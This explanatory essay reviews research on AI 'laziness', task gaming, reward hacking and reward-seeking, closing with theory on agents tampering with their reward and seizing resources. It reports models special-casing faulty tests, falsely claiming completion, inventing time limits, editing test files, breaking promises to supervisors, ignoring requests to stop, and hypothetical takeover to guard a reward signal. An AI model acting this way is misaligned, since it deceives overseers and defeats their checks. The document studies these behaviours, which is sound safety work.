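With 10 errors, the model nearly always tried to repair something before it gave up, and it typically took 56 steps, which looks more like failure than avoidance. With 258 errors, 93% of the runs that ended in giving up contained no repair. The model would write the script, which blocked the change, and then stop. In one run it then described the blocked change as proof that the script worked.

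Cheating did not clearly increase with the number of errors, though with 100 runs per condition the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 percentage points or more. A larger job mainly made the model do less. This matters for the argument about easy paths because stopping is often easier than cheating.

The researchers then added a note about grading to the version with 258 errors. The model began a repair and checked its progress in 1 run out of 100 when the note said that only a complete repair would earn credit, and in 41 when it said that credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed. The model never finished the repair, and it cheated in 12 runs under each note. The researchers didn't actually reward the work.

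So the model could have started the repairs in many of the runs where it didn't. An agent with no aversion to work could also have responded to the two notes as the model did. Each run had a limit of 100 steps, too few to fix 258 errors. Under all-or-nothing grading, an unfinished attempt scores zero, so even a tiny downside to trying is enough reason not to. With partial credit, every repair raises the score.

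The researchers think the model was reacting to the number of errors itself, since it never worked out how much work 258 errors would take to fix. In this program the number was a fair guide to the effort, because each error needed about one changed line. A better test would separate the number of errors from the effort, for example by comparing a program with 258 errors that all come from one faulty definition with a program with 10 errors that each need a long repair. A model would give up more often on the first program if it reacts to the number, and on the second if it estimates the effort.

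### Making unfinished work look finished

Task gaming means making a task look complete when it is not. It often saves work, so it is easy to mistake for laziness. Given a similar program with 258 errors, DeepSeek v4 Pro left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs. It typically wrote a script that checked only the files in the change it was saving, although its instructions were to check every file.

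Researchers tested whether task gaming was a crude habit, a misreading of the instructions, or a response to grading. In one experiment, they asked DeepSeek to write a function that recognises prime numbers. One of its six tests was wrong, because it required the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model could read the scoring program. An honest solution scored five-sixths in one version of the experiment and zero in the other.

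DeepSeek wrote a special case for the faulty test more often when honest work scored zero, even if the instructions forbade special cases. The amount of partial credit made little difference as long as honest work earned some. The behaviour wasn't a crude habit, because a habit would not have depended on the scoring. Saving effort can't explain it either, because adding a special case for 7 takes slightly more work than leaving it out. The model also gamed tasks less when it expected someone to check them properly.

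A misreading of the instructions doesn't explain everything. In another test, agents had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds. When an agent was just short of the target, the researchers told it that the project had been cancelled, nobody would keep the work and no more was needed. An agent that wanted to avoid work would have stopped, but DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept trying. Gemini did so even when the researchers asked it to end the session at once.

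A model can also game a task after a lot of honest effort. In one run of the chart task, DeepSeek worked for more than 100 steps, and at one point undid everything and started again. It then sped up the chart by spoiling its appearance, and reported success. In other runs, the timing program sometimes gave slow readings because the computer was busy. DeepSeek used these as an excuse to declare that the chart would load fast enough on a better machine, though it had never measured a time below the limit.

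A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its motives. While deciding whether to cheat on the prime-number task, DeepSeek sometimes wrote that it wanted to pass. When the researchers went back to those points and had the model continue without such a sentence, it cheated about 5 percentage points less often on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command that doesn't exist. Admitting ignorance would usually take fewer words. The correlation suggests a general habit of trying to look successful, but it might instead reflect the priorities of the companies that made the models.

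### Stopping before the end

Everyday complaints about lazy AI mostly concern long tasks. In Redwood Research's account of Claude Opus 4.5, the parts of a task that the model left out were usually harder, more likely to go wrong, and difficult to check automatically. In one case, the task was to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed.

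Opus 4.5 seemed able to tell that such work was incomplete. When the author asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. When an AI reviewer pointed out something missing, it often cited time limits that didn't exist. Giving it a budget made the problem worse, because it used the budget as a reason to stop.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a case where one cause is easier to isolate. When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model took shortcuts or left work undone if it believed its context window was almost full. The model consistently underestimated how much room it had left.

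Cognition fixed this by enabling a context window of a million tokens but stopping the agent from using more than 200,000. The model then behaved normally. It had no more usable room than before, but it believed it did. A liking for ease is a poor explanation, because a larger window would not make rest less attractive. The model was probably responding to apparent scarcity, either by reasoning about it or through a habit from training.

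The model didn't always save tokens as its context window filled up. Near the end, it wrote more notes for itself, and in some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Cognition gives no figures for any of this. A full window can't explain every case of stopping early. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.6 tended to leave work unfinished after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, although its window holds a million.

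Unfinished answers are not new. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked the older model GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. With an extra instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, it wrote 988, so it had been able to write the full length. (They also changed a setting that makes the output more random, so the instruction may not deserve all the credit.)

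The problem may be shrinking. In April 2026, Redwood Research's essay gave a 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year, with more confidence about early stopping than about overselling. That September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. That fits the forecast, but the Redwood essay also reports that Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were much more favourable than its author's experience of them.

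### Models that do too much

If models had a strong general tendency to save effort, it should be most visible on easy tasks, where extra work brings no benefit. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that, on tasks a model could solve at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one set of software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the number of times the agent called the model roughly doubled.

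The user picks the setting, so some of this extra work is obedience. But a high setting worked more like a fixed multiplier, increasing effort even when there was nothing left to solve. The models could have treated it as permission to think for longer if necessary. Some of the extra work was checking. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, it made about twice as many checks at high effort.

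Higher effort also led the model to take more shortcuts instead of doing tasks in the intended way. The software projects' records sometimes included the official fix for the bug, and GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. The researchers then removed those records and restricted the model's internet access. At extra-high effort, it still tried to find an answer online on 68.2% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

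Some overwork has nothing to do with an effort setting. In the research on task gaming, Gemini 3.5 Flash took an average of 13.6 steps, and as many as 80, to answer a question about what an isolated workspace was for. It explored far more of the workspace than the question required. DeepSeek v4 Pro averaged 4.9 steps.

Low effort doesn't necessarily lead to careless work either. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office jobs, such as processing refunds and sorting bug reports. In each job, the agent had to finish a short queue of items, one of which couldn't be completed within the rules. The agent also had access to a forbidden tool that would have completed that item. Across 840 runs, at low and maximum effort, the agent always handled the ordinary items correctly, set the impossible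 one aside and never used the forbidden tool.

At the low setting, the agent used about 43% fewer output tokens but made almost the same number of tool calls, so it mostly thought less and did the same work. However, the queues were short and had clear rules, so the agent had little temptation to give up. There were only 30 runs in which the agent, before dealing with the impossible item, learned that the forbidden tool would count towards its target.

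Some models even seem to prefer hard tasks. *Task Preferences* summarises a test in which Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview compare 3,600 invented tasks in pairs. Its preferences had a stronger positive correlation with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more independence. A model that prefers hard tasks can still avoid tedious ones, because a task like converting 160 temperatures is long but not difficult.

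### Do models try harder for what they prefer?

A model's preference between two tasks may have no effect on how well it does either one. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this with five leading models. They first measured which entities each model preferred, and two methods gave consistent answers. These preferences affected the models' advice about donations, and the models more often refused to recommend donating to entities they liked less.

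The preferences had much less effect on performance. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the work was connected with an entity they preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. On complex agent tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had said they preferred in return for good writing. For example, a model might enter an essay competition in which a sponsor would save 60 giant pandas if the model won. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, reports that none of the seven models wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 human lives.

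The models could have written better. When the researchers told them to try as hard as they could, a panel of AI judges preferred the results on all four kinds of writing task. Of 59 measured features of the text, 88% moved in the direction the judges liked. When the models were instead told that a win would lead to an outcome they preferred, only 52.5% did, which is about chance. The stated outcome did sometimes affect the models, since they wrote worse when a win would have funded something harmful, such as research into biological weapons. This is some evidence against one commenter's suggestion that the models could tell the competition was fake.

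This experiment also suggests that models hold back on essays but not on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The strongest appeal for effort did not improve their scores on those tests. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can score a mathematical answer exactly during training, whereas an adequate essay may score nearly as well as an excellent one.

*Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long models persisted in an agent task depended on who would receive a donation from it. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than the quality of the finished work. All three experiments varied who or what would benefit from the work, and none tested whether a model does worse on a task because it is long or tedious.

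### Which experiments would separate the causes?

One possible cause is imitation. Models learn from text by people who complain about dull jobs, put them off and give up when the work seems pointless. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found similar patterns in five older models, including GPT-4o. The models reported little motivation for repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion. Given a choice between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. Telling them a task was meaningless made their answers shorter and worse.

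Some of these reactions are hard to explain unless the models copied them from people. Promising the models $1,000 made them more likely to choose a task, although they had no way to spend the money. Their aversion to tedium could also come from imitating people, and if more capable models imitate people better, that would help explain why the aversion grows with capability. However, Wang and colleagues point out that developers train models to act as helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant should accept tedious work.

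Researchers could separate the effects of imitation and later training by repeating the tedium experiment on one model after each stage of its development. After pretraining, a model only continues text, so the choice would have to appear in a story. If the model had a bored clerk choose the short list but gave a spreadsheet program no preference, that would suggest imitation. If the preference for the short list appeared only during reinforcement learning, the cause would more likely be a length penalty or the grading.

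Length penalties can shorten a model's work on tasks outside its training. Wang and colleagues argue that saving tokens can't explain why models avoid tedious tasks more than creative ones of equal length. Their argument rules out a uniform habit of brevity, but developers may penalise length mainly on problems that a program can check. Models might then learn to be brief on those problems but not on creative tasks. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with a length penalty on checkable tasks and another with the same penalty on creative ones. If the penalty is responsible, the second copy should avoid long creative tasks instead.

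Grading that rewards apparent success should make a model neglect whatever the grader can't see, even if doing it properly would take little work. Redwood Research thinks that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause of the behaviour it describes. But the parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were both difficult and hard to check, so either poor grading or a dislike of effort could explain these cases. A clearer test would give an agent a project with a long part that a program checks and a short part that nobody checks. An agent that wanted to look successful would skip the short part, while one that wanted to avoid work would be more likely to skip the long part.

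Lack of ability can look like any of these. A model that can fix one error may lose track after fifty, and a model that expects to fail has a reason not to start. Researchers could give Qwen each of its 258 errors in a separate session. If it fixed them all, it would have the basic skill, and it must have stopped early because of the length of the job or its reaction to the number of errors. Researchers could then tell Qwen that it had fixed every error separately. If it still didn't attempt the full list, an expectation of failure would be a less likely explanation.

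Showing that a model prefers ease for its own sake would require the test described earlier, in which an agent can work now to avoid more work later. For example, a model could be offered the chance to convert 20 temperatures today instead of 60 tomorrow. If it accepted, a reliable program would convert the 60. None of these studies included such a test.

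## Can rewarded shortcuts turn into a goal?

Suppose a coding agent earned high scores in training by telling the checker to ignore faulty files. This is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The agent may have learned only a habit of silencing checkers, or it may have learned to aim for something the habit brought about, such as a clean report, a high score or less work. The agent would behave the same way in training in either case, but its behavior in a new job can depend on which it learned.

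Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking is a kind of action, while reward-seeking is a way of choosing actions, in which the model works out what would score highly and does that. In a famous early case, a program playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points instead of racing. It couldn't have been seeking reward, because it had no concept of reward. Models also seek reward without hacking it. A model may consider faking a test result, then behave exactly as its designers wanted and solve the problem properly, but for a reason they didn't want, which is that the grader would probably notice the fake.

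### Does reward shape habits or wants?

In 2022 several prominent writers on AI risk expected reinforcement learning to produce agents that want reward. The researcher Alex Turner objected in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's view, reward is a signal the training program uses to change the network. After a high-scoring attempt, the program strengthens whatever computations led to the actions, and these need not include any thought of reward.

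*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses Turner's example of a robot with a circuit that starts a grabbing routine whenever the robot sees trash near the centre of its view. If picking up trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. The robot gets better at earning reward without wanting it, and it would go on grabbing trash if the reward stopped. On this view, a coding agent that silences checkers has probably learned a similar rule, and a length penalty would produce many small habits of writing less instead of a wish to save tokens.

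This is a good reason not to assume that an agent wants whatever its training rewarded, but it doesn't show that reward can never become the aim. A language model's pretraining data includes text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. If the model sometimes thinks about its grader, and those thoughts raise its score, training will strengthen them as it strengthened the robot's grabbing circuit. Whether this happens depends on the model and its training.

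### Different motives, the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris try to put the rival predictions into one framework. They define a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular outcome. Training selects a motivation if the behaviour the motivation produces increases its influence over what the model does. A motivation is fit to the extent that it causes its own selection.

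Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge the work. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

- Fitness-seeking: the agent pursues its own selection, or something closely tied to it. Reward-seeking is the best-known case.
- Scheming: the agent pursues something that selection will help it to achieve later, such as long-term power.
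- A bundle of narrower drives: one drive might be to pass every test, including faulty ones, and another to please the reward model.

Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour in training could not tell these motivations apart. An agent with the motivation its developers intended may score worse. If it wants to write correct programs, it won't add a special case for a faulty test, so it loses a point that the other three would get.

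Fitness also depends on which shortcuts an agent can take. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an agent that wants to raise the reward recorded in a log file. As long as it can do this only by passing tests, training strengthens the motivation. If the agent learns to edit the log file, but the training program doesn't take its scores from that file, editing earns no reward and the motivation loses influence. Training can therefore remove a goal because the agent found an easy way to achieve it.

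If several motivations can all earn the maximum reward, one factor that might favour some over others is how well they cope with unfamiliar tasks. A bundle of drives may contain nothing suited to a new kind of grader, while a reward-seeker can work out what the grader rewards. Suppose that 5% of tasks are unfamiliar, that a reward-seeker scores 1 on every task, and that a bundle scores 1 on familiar tasks and 0.5 on the others. The bundle then averages 0.975. If each motivation gained influence in proportion to its score, reward-seeking could start with a tenth of the bundle's influence and catch up after about 91 rounds. Real training could be much slower, and the bundle might acquire a suitable drive in the meantime. By this reasoning, Mallen and Shlegeris expect unfamiliar tasks to shift influence towards general motivations such as fitness-seeking and scheming. Apollo Research's framework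 for measuring selection pressures could help to test such arguments.

Other considerations favour the bundle. Developers may use only a few kinds of grader, in which case one drive for each would be enough. Acting on habit is also quicker than reasoning about a grader. Current models stay fairly close to their pretrained behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many finish reinforcement learning without ever trying hacks that would have scored well. They say a motivation's fitness, like the evidence in a statistical argument, has to be combined with how likely that motivation was beforehand.

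They also accept that the framework may be of little use if the order of events matters a lot. For example, an agent that got caught a few times early in training might never try a subtler version of the same hack, even if it would have worked. One commenter noted that the framework also leaves out the possibility that a capable AI might reflect on its own motivations and change them.

Developers can tell some motivations apart with what researchers call an honest test, in which they make an agent a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A strict reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants to keep its influence refuses, as does one with the intended motivation. So the test can expose reward-seeking, but it can't show that an agent that refuses has good motives.

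### How far does hacking spread?

Training a model on some reward hacks can lead it to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some can be exploited just by adding a particular comment to the code, while others are difficult for the best open models to exploit. After training on some of the exploits, models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family also hacked more often on exploits left out of the training, whether or not they were asked to hack. They had learned something more general than individual tricks, but it might have been a broad habit of looking for weak checkers rather than a goal.

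Reward hacking can also lead to other kinds of misconduct. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their rewards also behaved worse in situations unlike their training. They used the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use to make their products. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites this study with two others in which narrow misbehaviour spread to behaviour such as harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research. The spread can be uneven. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic's research that tried to hack rewards when coding but behaved well in conversation.

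MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. This reduced the spread of misconduct. The hack was the same and earned the same reward, so the action alone can't have caused the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that an unauthorised hack strengthens any tendency in the model to go against its developers' wishes. If the instructions allow the hack, the model can perform it out of obedience, and training strengthens that obedience instead.

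This result is also some evidence against the idea that the undesirable behaviour spread because the model was learning to value saving work. If it had been, permission to use the hack should have made little difference, because the hack saves just as much work when it is allowed as when it is forbidden. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes permission as a partial remedy and cites later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

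*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* later reported a similar effect in open models, and one of the worst cases was a version of Olmo with 7 billion weights. Misconduct was more common in a version of training where the model reasoned about the hack. The reasoning may have given training a motive to strengthen, but the versions also differed in whether they included a certain penalty, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

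Agents have also cheated on real tests, both during training and when outside evaluators examined finished models. But an agent can cheat out of habit, to finish the task, or to get a high score, so counting cases of cheating can't show why it cheated.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader wants and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with several language models. They began with choices that make no difference to whether a program works, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. For each choice, they proceeded as follows:

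1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards single quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotes.

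Suppose the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap of 50 percentage points means the model follows the grader more than the leadership. If it followed the leadership more, the gap would be negative. A habit of using single quotes would raise both figures equally, so it would not create a gap. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

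The documents include a second party because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, the models assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. A model that merely wanted to help its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules this out.

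Capable models can recognise a test when the instructions state the grader's preference, though stating it there might seem simpler. In one case, a model said it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward by appearing not to seek it.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think that this training had not fully worked, partly because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

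### From hacking tests to pleasing graders

The most relevant evidence on whether a shortcut can become a goal comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Training rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model followed the grader's preference between two ways of building a list in Python. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

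Learning the shortcut seems to have made the models more inclined to do whatever they believed a grader would reward. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the change, because that has nothing to do with how a program builds a list, and the documents never mentioned the hack. A wish to save effort would not explain it either, since neither way of building a list avoided the task. The size of the effect varied a lot, however. The documents were about OpenAI, so they may have influenced Kimi K2.5 less, since another company made it. Redwood Research also had the impression that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply.

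The main study followed OpenAI's o3 through a single run of reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four versions from different stages of the run. For each version, they tested three features of code and all six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They trained two separate copies for each combination, making 36 models per version.

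Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but weaker on some longer ones.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. It could keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

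| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column shows how much the belief mattered. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing made the odds of a broken promise 68 times as high in the late version, but only twice as high in the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

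The late version had broken the promise in nearly 87% of attempts before it saw the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. One explanation is that the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as they usually do in this kind of training. An unthinking habit of finishing at any cost would not have changed so easily in response to a belief about the grader.

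### How strong is the evidence for reward-seeking?

The method can't distinguish between a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this and count both as reward-seeking. The method also doesn't show that a model would seize control of its own reward if it could. A model may care about passing whatever test it imagines without caring about the number the training program uses. For this reason, Meinke, who supervised the study, sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy".

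Anthropic's evidence also supports a modest reading. According to Højmark and colleagues, the company found that Claude Fable 5's internal signs of thinking about graders grew during training, and that suppressing them lowered its reward. But Anthropic's report, as quoted in the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (the forum version of their study), describes most of the effects as superficial. Suppression mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and it caused no striking increase in misconduct.

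The other difficulty is that the result for o3 comes from one training run. In December 2026, vigji reported trying to repeat it with Olmo 3 for an AI safety course project. Olmo's developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, so anyone can compare them. After training on documents about graders and other parties, Olmo did not show o3's shift towards the grader.

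The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning didn't make Olmo a reward-seeker. Its training may have given it less reason to think about graders than o3's did, for example because the tasks were less varied or harder to hack. If so, whether reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker depends on how developers train the model.

The method may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model is ambiguous. The model has to recall the documents while it works, which didn't always happen even in their own tests. Another possible reason is that vigji published adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, whereas the o3 study retrained the whole network. That difference can't fully explain the negative result, because Højmark and colleagues used adapters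 successfully on gpt-oss-120b. The negative result for the ordinary Olmo would be more convincing if the same method detected reward-seeking in a version trained to hack its tests.

Meinke wrote in December 2026 that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. This claim goes further than the controlled experiments, which found a clear increase in o3 and one model trained to hack, a small increase in another such model, and none in Olmo. The method may also become less useful, because more capable models might recognize that the documents are false, as one of the researchers expected in the discussion of the forum version.

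### Can training make a model care?

Training can also spread good behaviour beyond the tasks that it rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The conversations covered 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots 50 minutes before an important visit, just to make their lights look brighter. To answer well, the AI has to avoid the risk of updating them all and state plainly what risk remains.

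The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation. The first had only ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, they replaced 5% of the ordinary material with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the desired trait. They compared the models on 53 evaluations, most of which other people had designed for other purposes. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

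In another version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including measures of reward hacking in code and of deception. A rule about medical advice would not stop a model from faking a test result, so training had affected something more general. The model trained on the full range of conversations also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical answers.

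This looks like the opposite of hacking that spreads to other misconduct, but it doesn't show that honesty has become a goal in itself for the model. A reward-seeker that learned from the health conversations that graders reward honesty would also become more honest in other evaluations. The improvement in coding is harder to explain this way, since a successful hack would normally earn a high score. But the model might have come to expect stricter graders everywhere.

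The method used on o3 could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could teach one copy of the improved model that graders reward finishing the task by any means, and another that graders reward honesty. If both copies kept their promises, honesty would depend less on the model's beliefs about grading. If only the second copy kept its promises, the training would have changed what the model expected graders to reward, but the model would still be aiming for their approval.

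The results also depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own conversations, since OpenAI has not released its training data. They got the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with two other models. They suspect that their conversations were not good enough to improve those models and that newer models have less room for improvement.

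### A good score or an easy life?

Of the motives that a shortcut might leave behind, a motive to score well has the best support. It differs from a motive to save effort, and the two come apart when the only way to get a good score is hard. Suppose that the coding agent moves to a job where the grader runs the program, and only a repair that takes 20 hours will make it work:

| What the agent learned | Ignoring faulty files earns a high score | Only a 20-hour repair earns a high score | Nobody grades the work |
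|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of silencing checkers | Ignores the files | Ignores the files | Ignores the files |
| To want a high score | Ignores the files | Works for 20 hours | Hard to predict |
| To want a high score and little work | Ignores the files | Depends on how much it dislikes work | Does nothing |
| To want a working program | Repairs the program | Works for 20 hours | Works for 20 hours |

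In the first column, which represents training, three of the four agents behave the same way. In the second, the agent that only wants a high score works as hard as the one that wants a working program. How the score-seeking agent would behave without a grader is uncertain because it would have no score to aim for. Mallen and Shlegeris think it might act as if it were still in training, in case it is.

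Training also tends to weaken a dislike of work, as it would a signal like fatigue, unless effort itself lowers the score. If developers penalise effort enough that quick work scores best, an agent that only wants a high score will choose quick work too, so it will no longer outscore an agent that dislikes work by working harder.

The promise-breaking experiment comes close to a real case of this conflict. Keeping the promise gave the model an honest reason to stop, and it could have ended the task with a short message. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it completed the work in most attempts. A model that mainly wanted to avoid work would have used the promise as a reason to stop. But the main results don't include how many tokens each choice took, and the tasks were fairly short, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether o3 would have worked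 for 20 hours. Similarly, Qwen's willingness to start on its 258 errors depended heavily on whether it expected credit for partial repairs.

The same method could directly measure a leaning towards easy work. One copy of a model would learn that graders prefer brief work and users prefer thorough work, and another would learn the reverse. Suppose the first copy works briefly 90% of the time and the second 20%. The log-odds of these rates, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 2.20 and −1.39. Half the difference, 1.79, measures how much more the model follows graders than users. The average, 0.41, measures its leaning towards brief work when the two parties' preferences cancel out, and is equivalent to working briefly 60% of the time. An average near zero would mean no such leaning. A positive average could come from a liking for ease or from a habit left by a length penalty, and this method could not distinguish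 between the two.

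## Would the easiest path be harmless to people?

Even if an AI with lasting goals preferred easy routes, that preference alone would not make it likely to leave people alone. Seizing power would be a lot of work, so the AI might instead set its own score to the maximum and do nothing more, stop as soon as its results were good enough, or find that getting along with people took less effort than fighting them. But it would take more than a preference for easy routes to make any of these outcomes likely.

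### An agent that rewards itself

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that no superintelligent AI would bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the joke answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry about an AI that fixates on making paperclips. A forum post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, argues seriously that an AI clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips would find it easier to swap its goal for a simpler one, or to change the part of its memory that records its score.

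There is some theoretical support for this. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with whatever it likes. If an agent's reward arrives as part of its observations, it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will start to use the box, at the latest, when

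*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns an average of 0.5, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

The agent's calculation doesn't include effort. It uses the box because the box gives more reward than doing its task honestly, and it would do so even if the box were hard to program. Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, a rewritten agent stops faking its reward, so the original agent gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. It therefore behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive, rather than resting once it has the box. Ring and Orseau compare the box to a drug, but unlike many human addicts, this agent can still reason and observe the world.

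*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent may come to care about its reward signal even if its developers meant the signal to stand for something else. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives an example. A box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Its past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent would try to control what the camera sees.

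It would also want the camera to go on seeing a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, so a powerful enough agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of losing control of its signal, it can expect about 100 years of full reward. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 1,000 years, a gain nine times as large as what it already had. An agent that plans only one day ahead would gain almost nothing, because its risk over a day is only about 0.003%. Bach's idle AI is therefore less plausible the further ahead its goals extend. A strong dislike of effort could also make it stop guarding the signal sooner.

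The signal may not be easy to reach, either. If people protect it, an agent might have to overcome them first, and that hard task would be part of the hack. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes how an agent that took over the world could then give itself maximal reward for the rest of its life.

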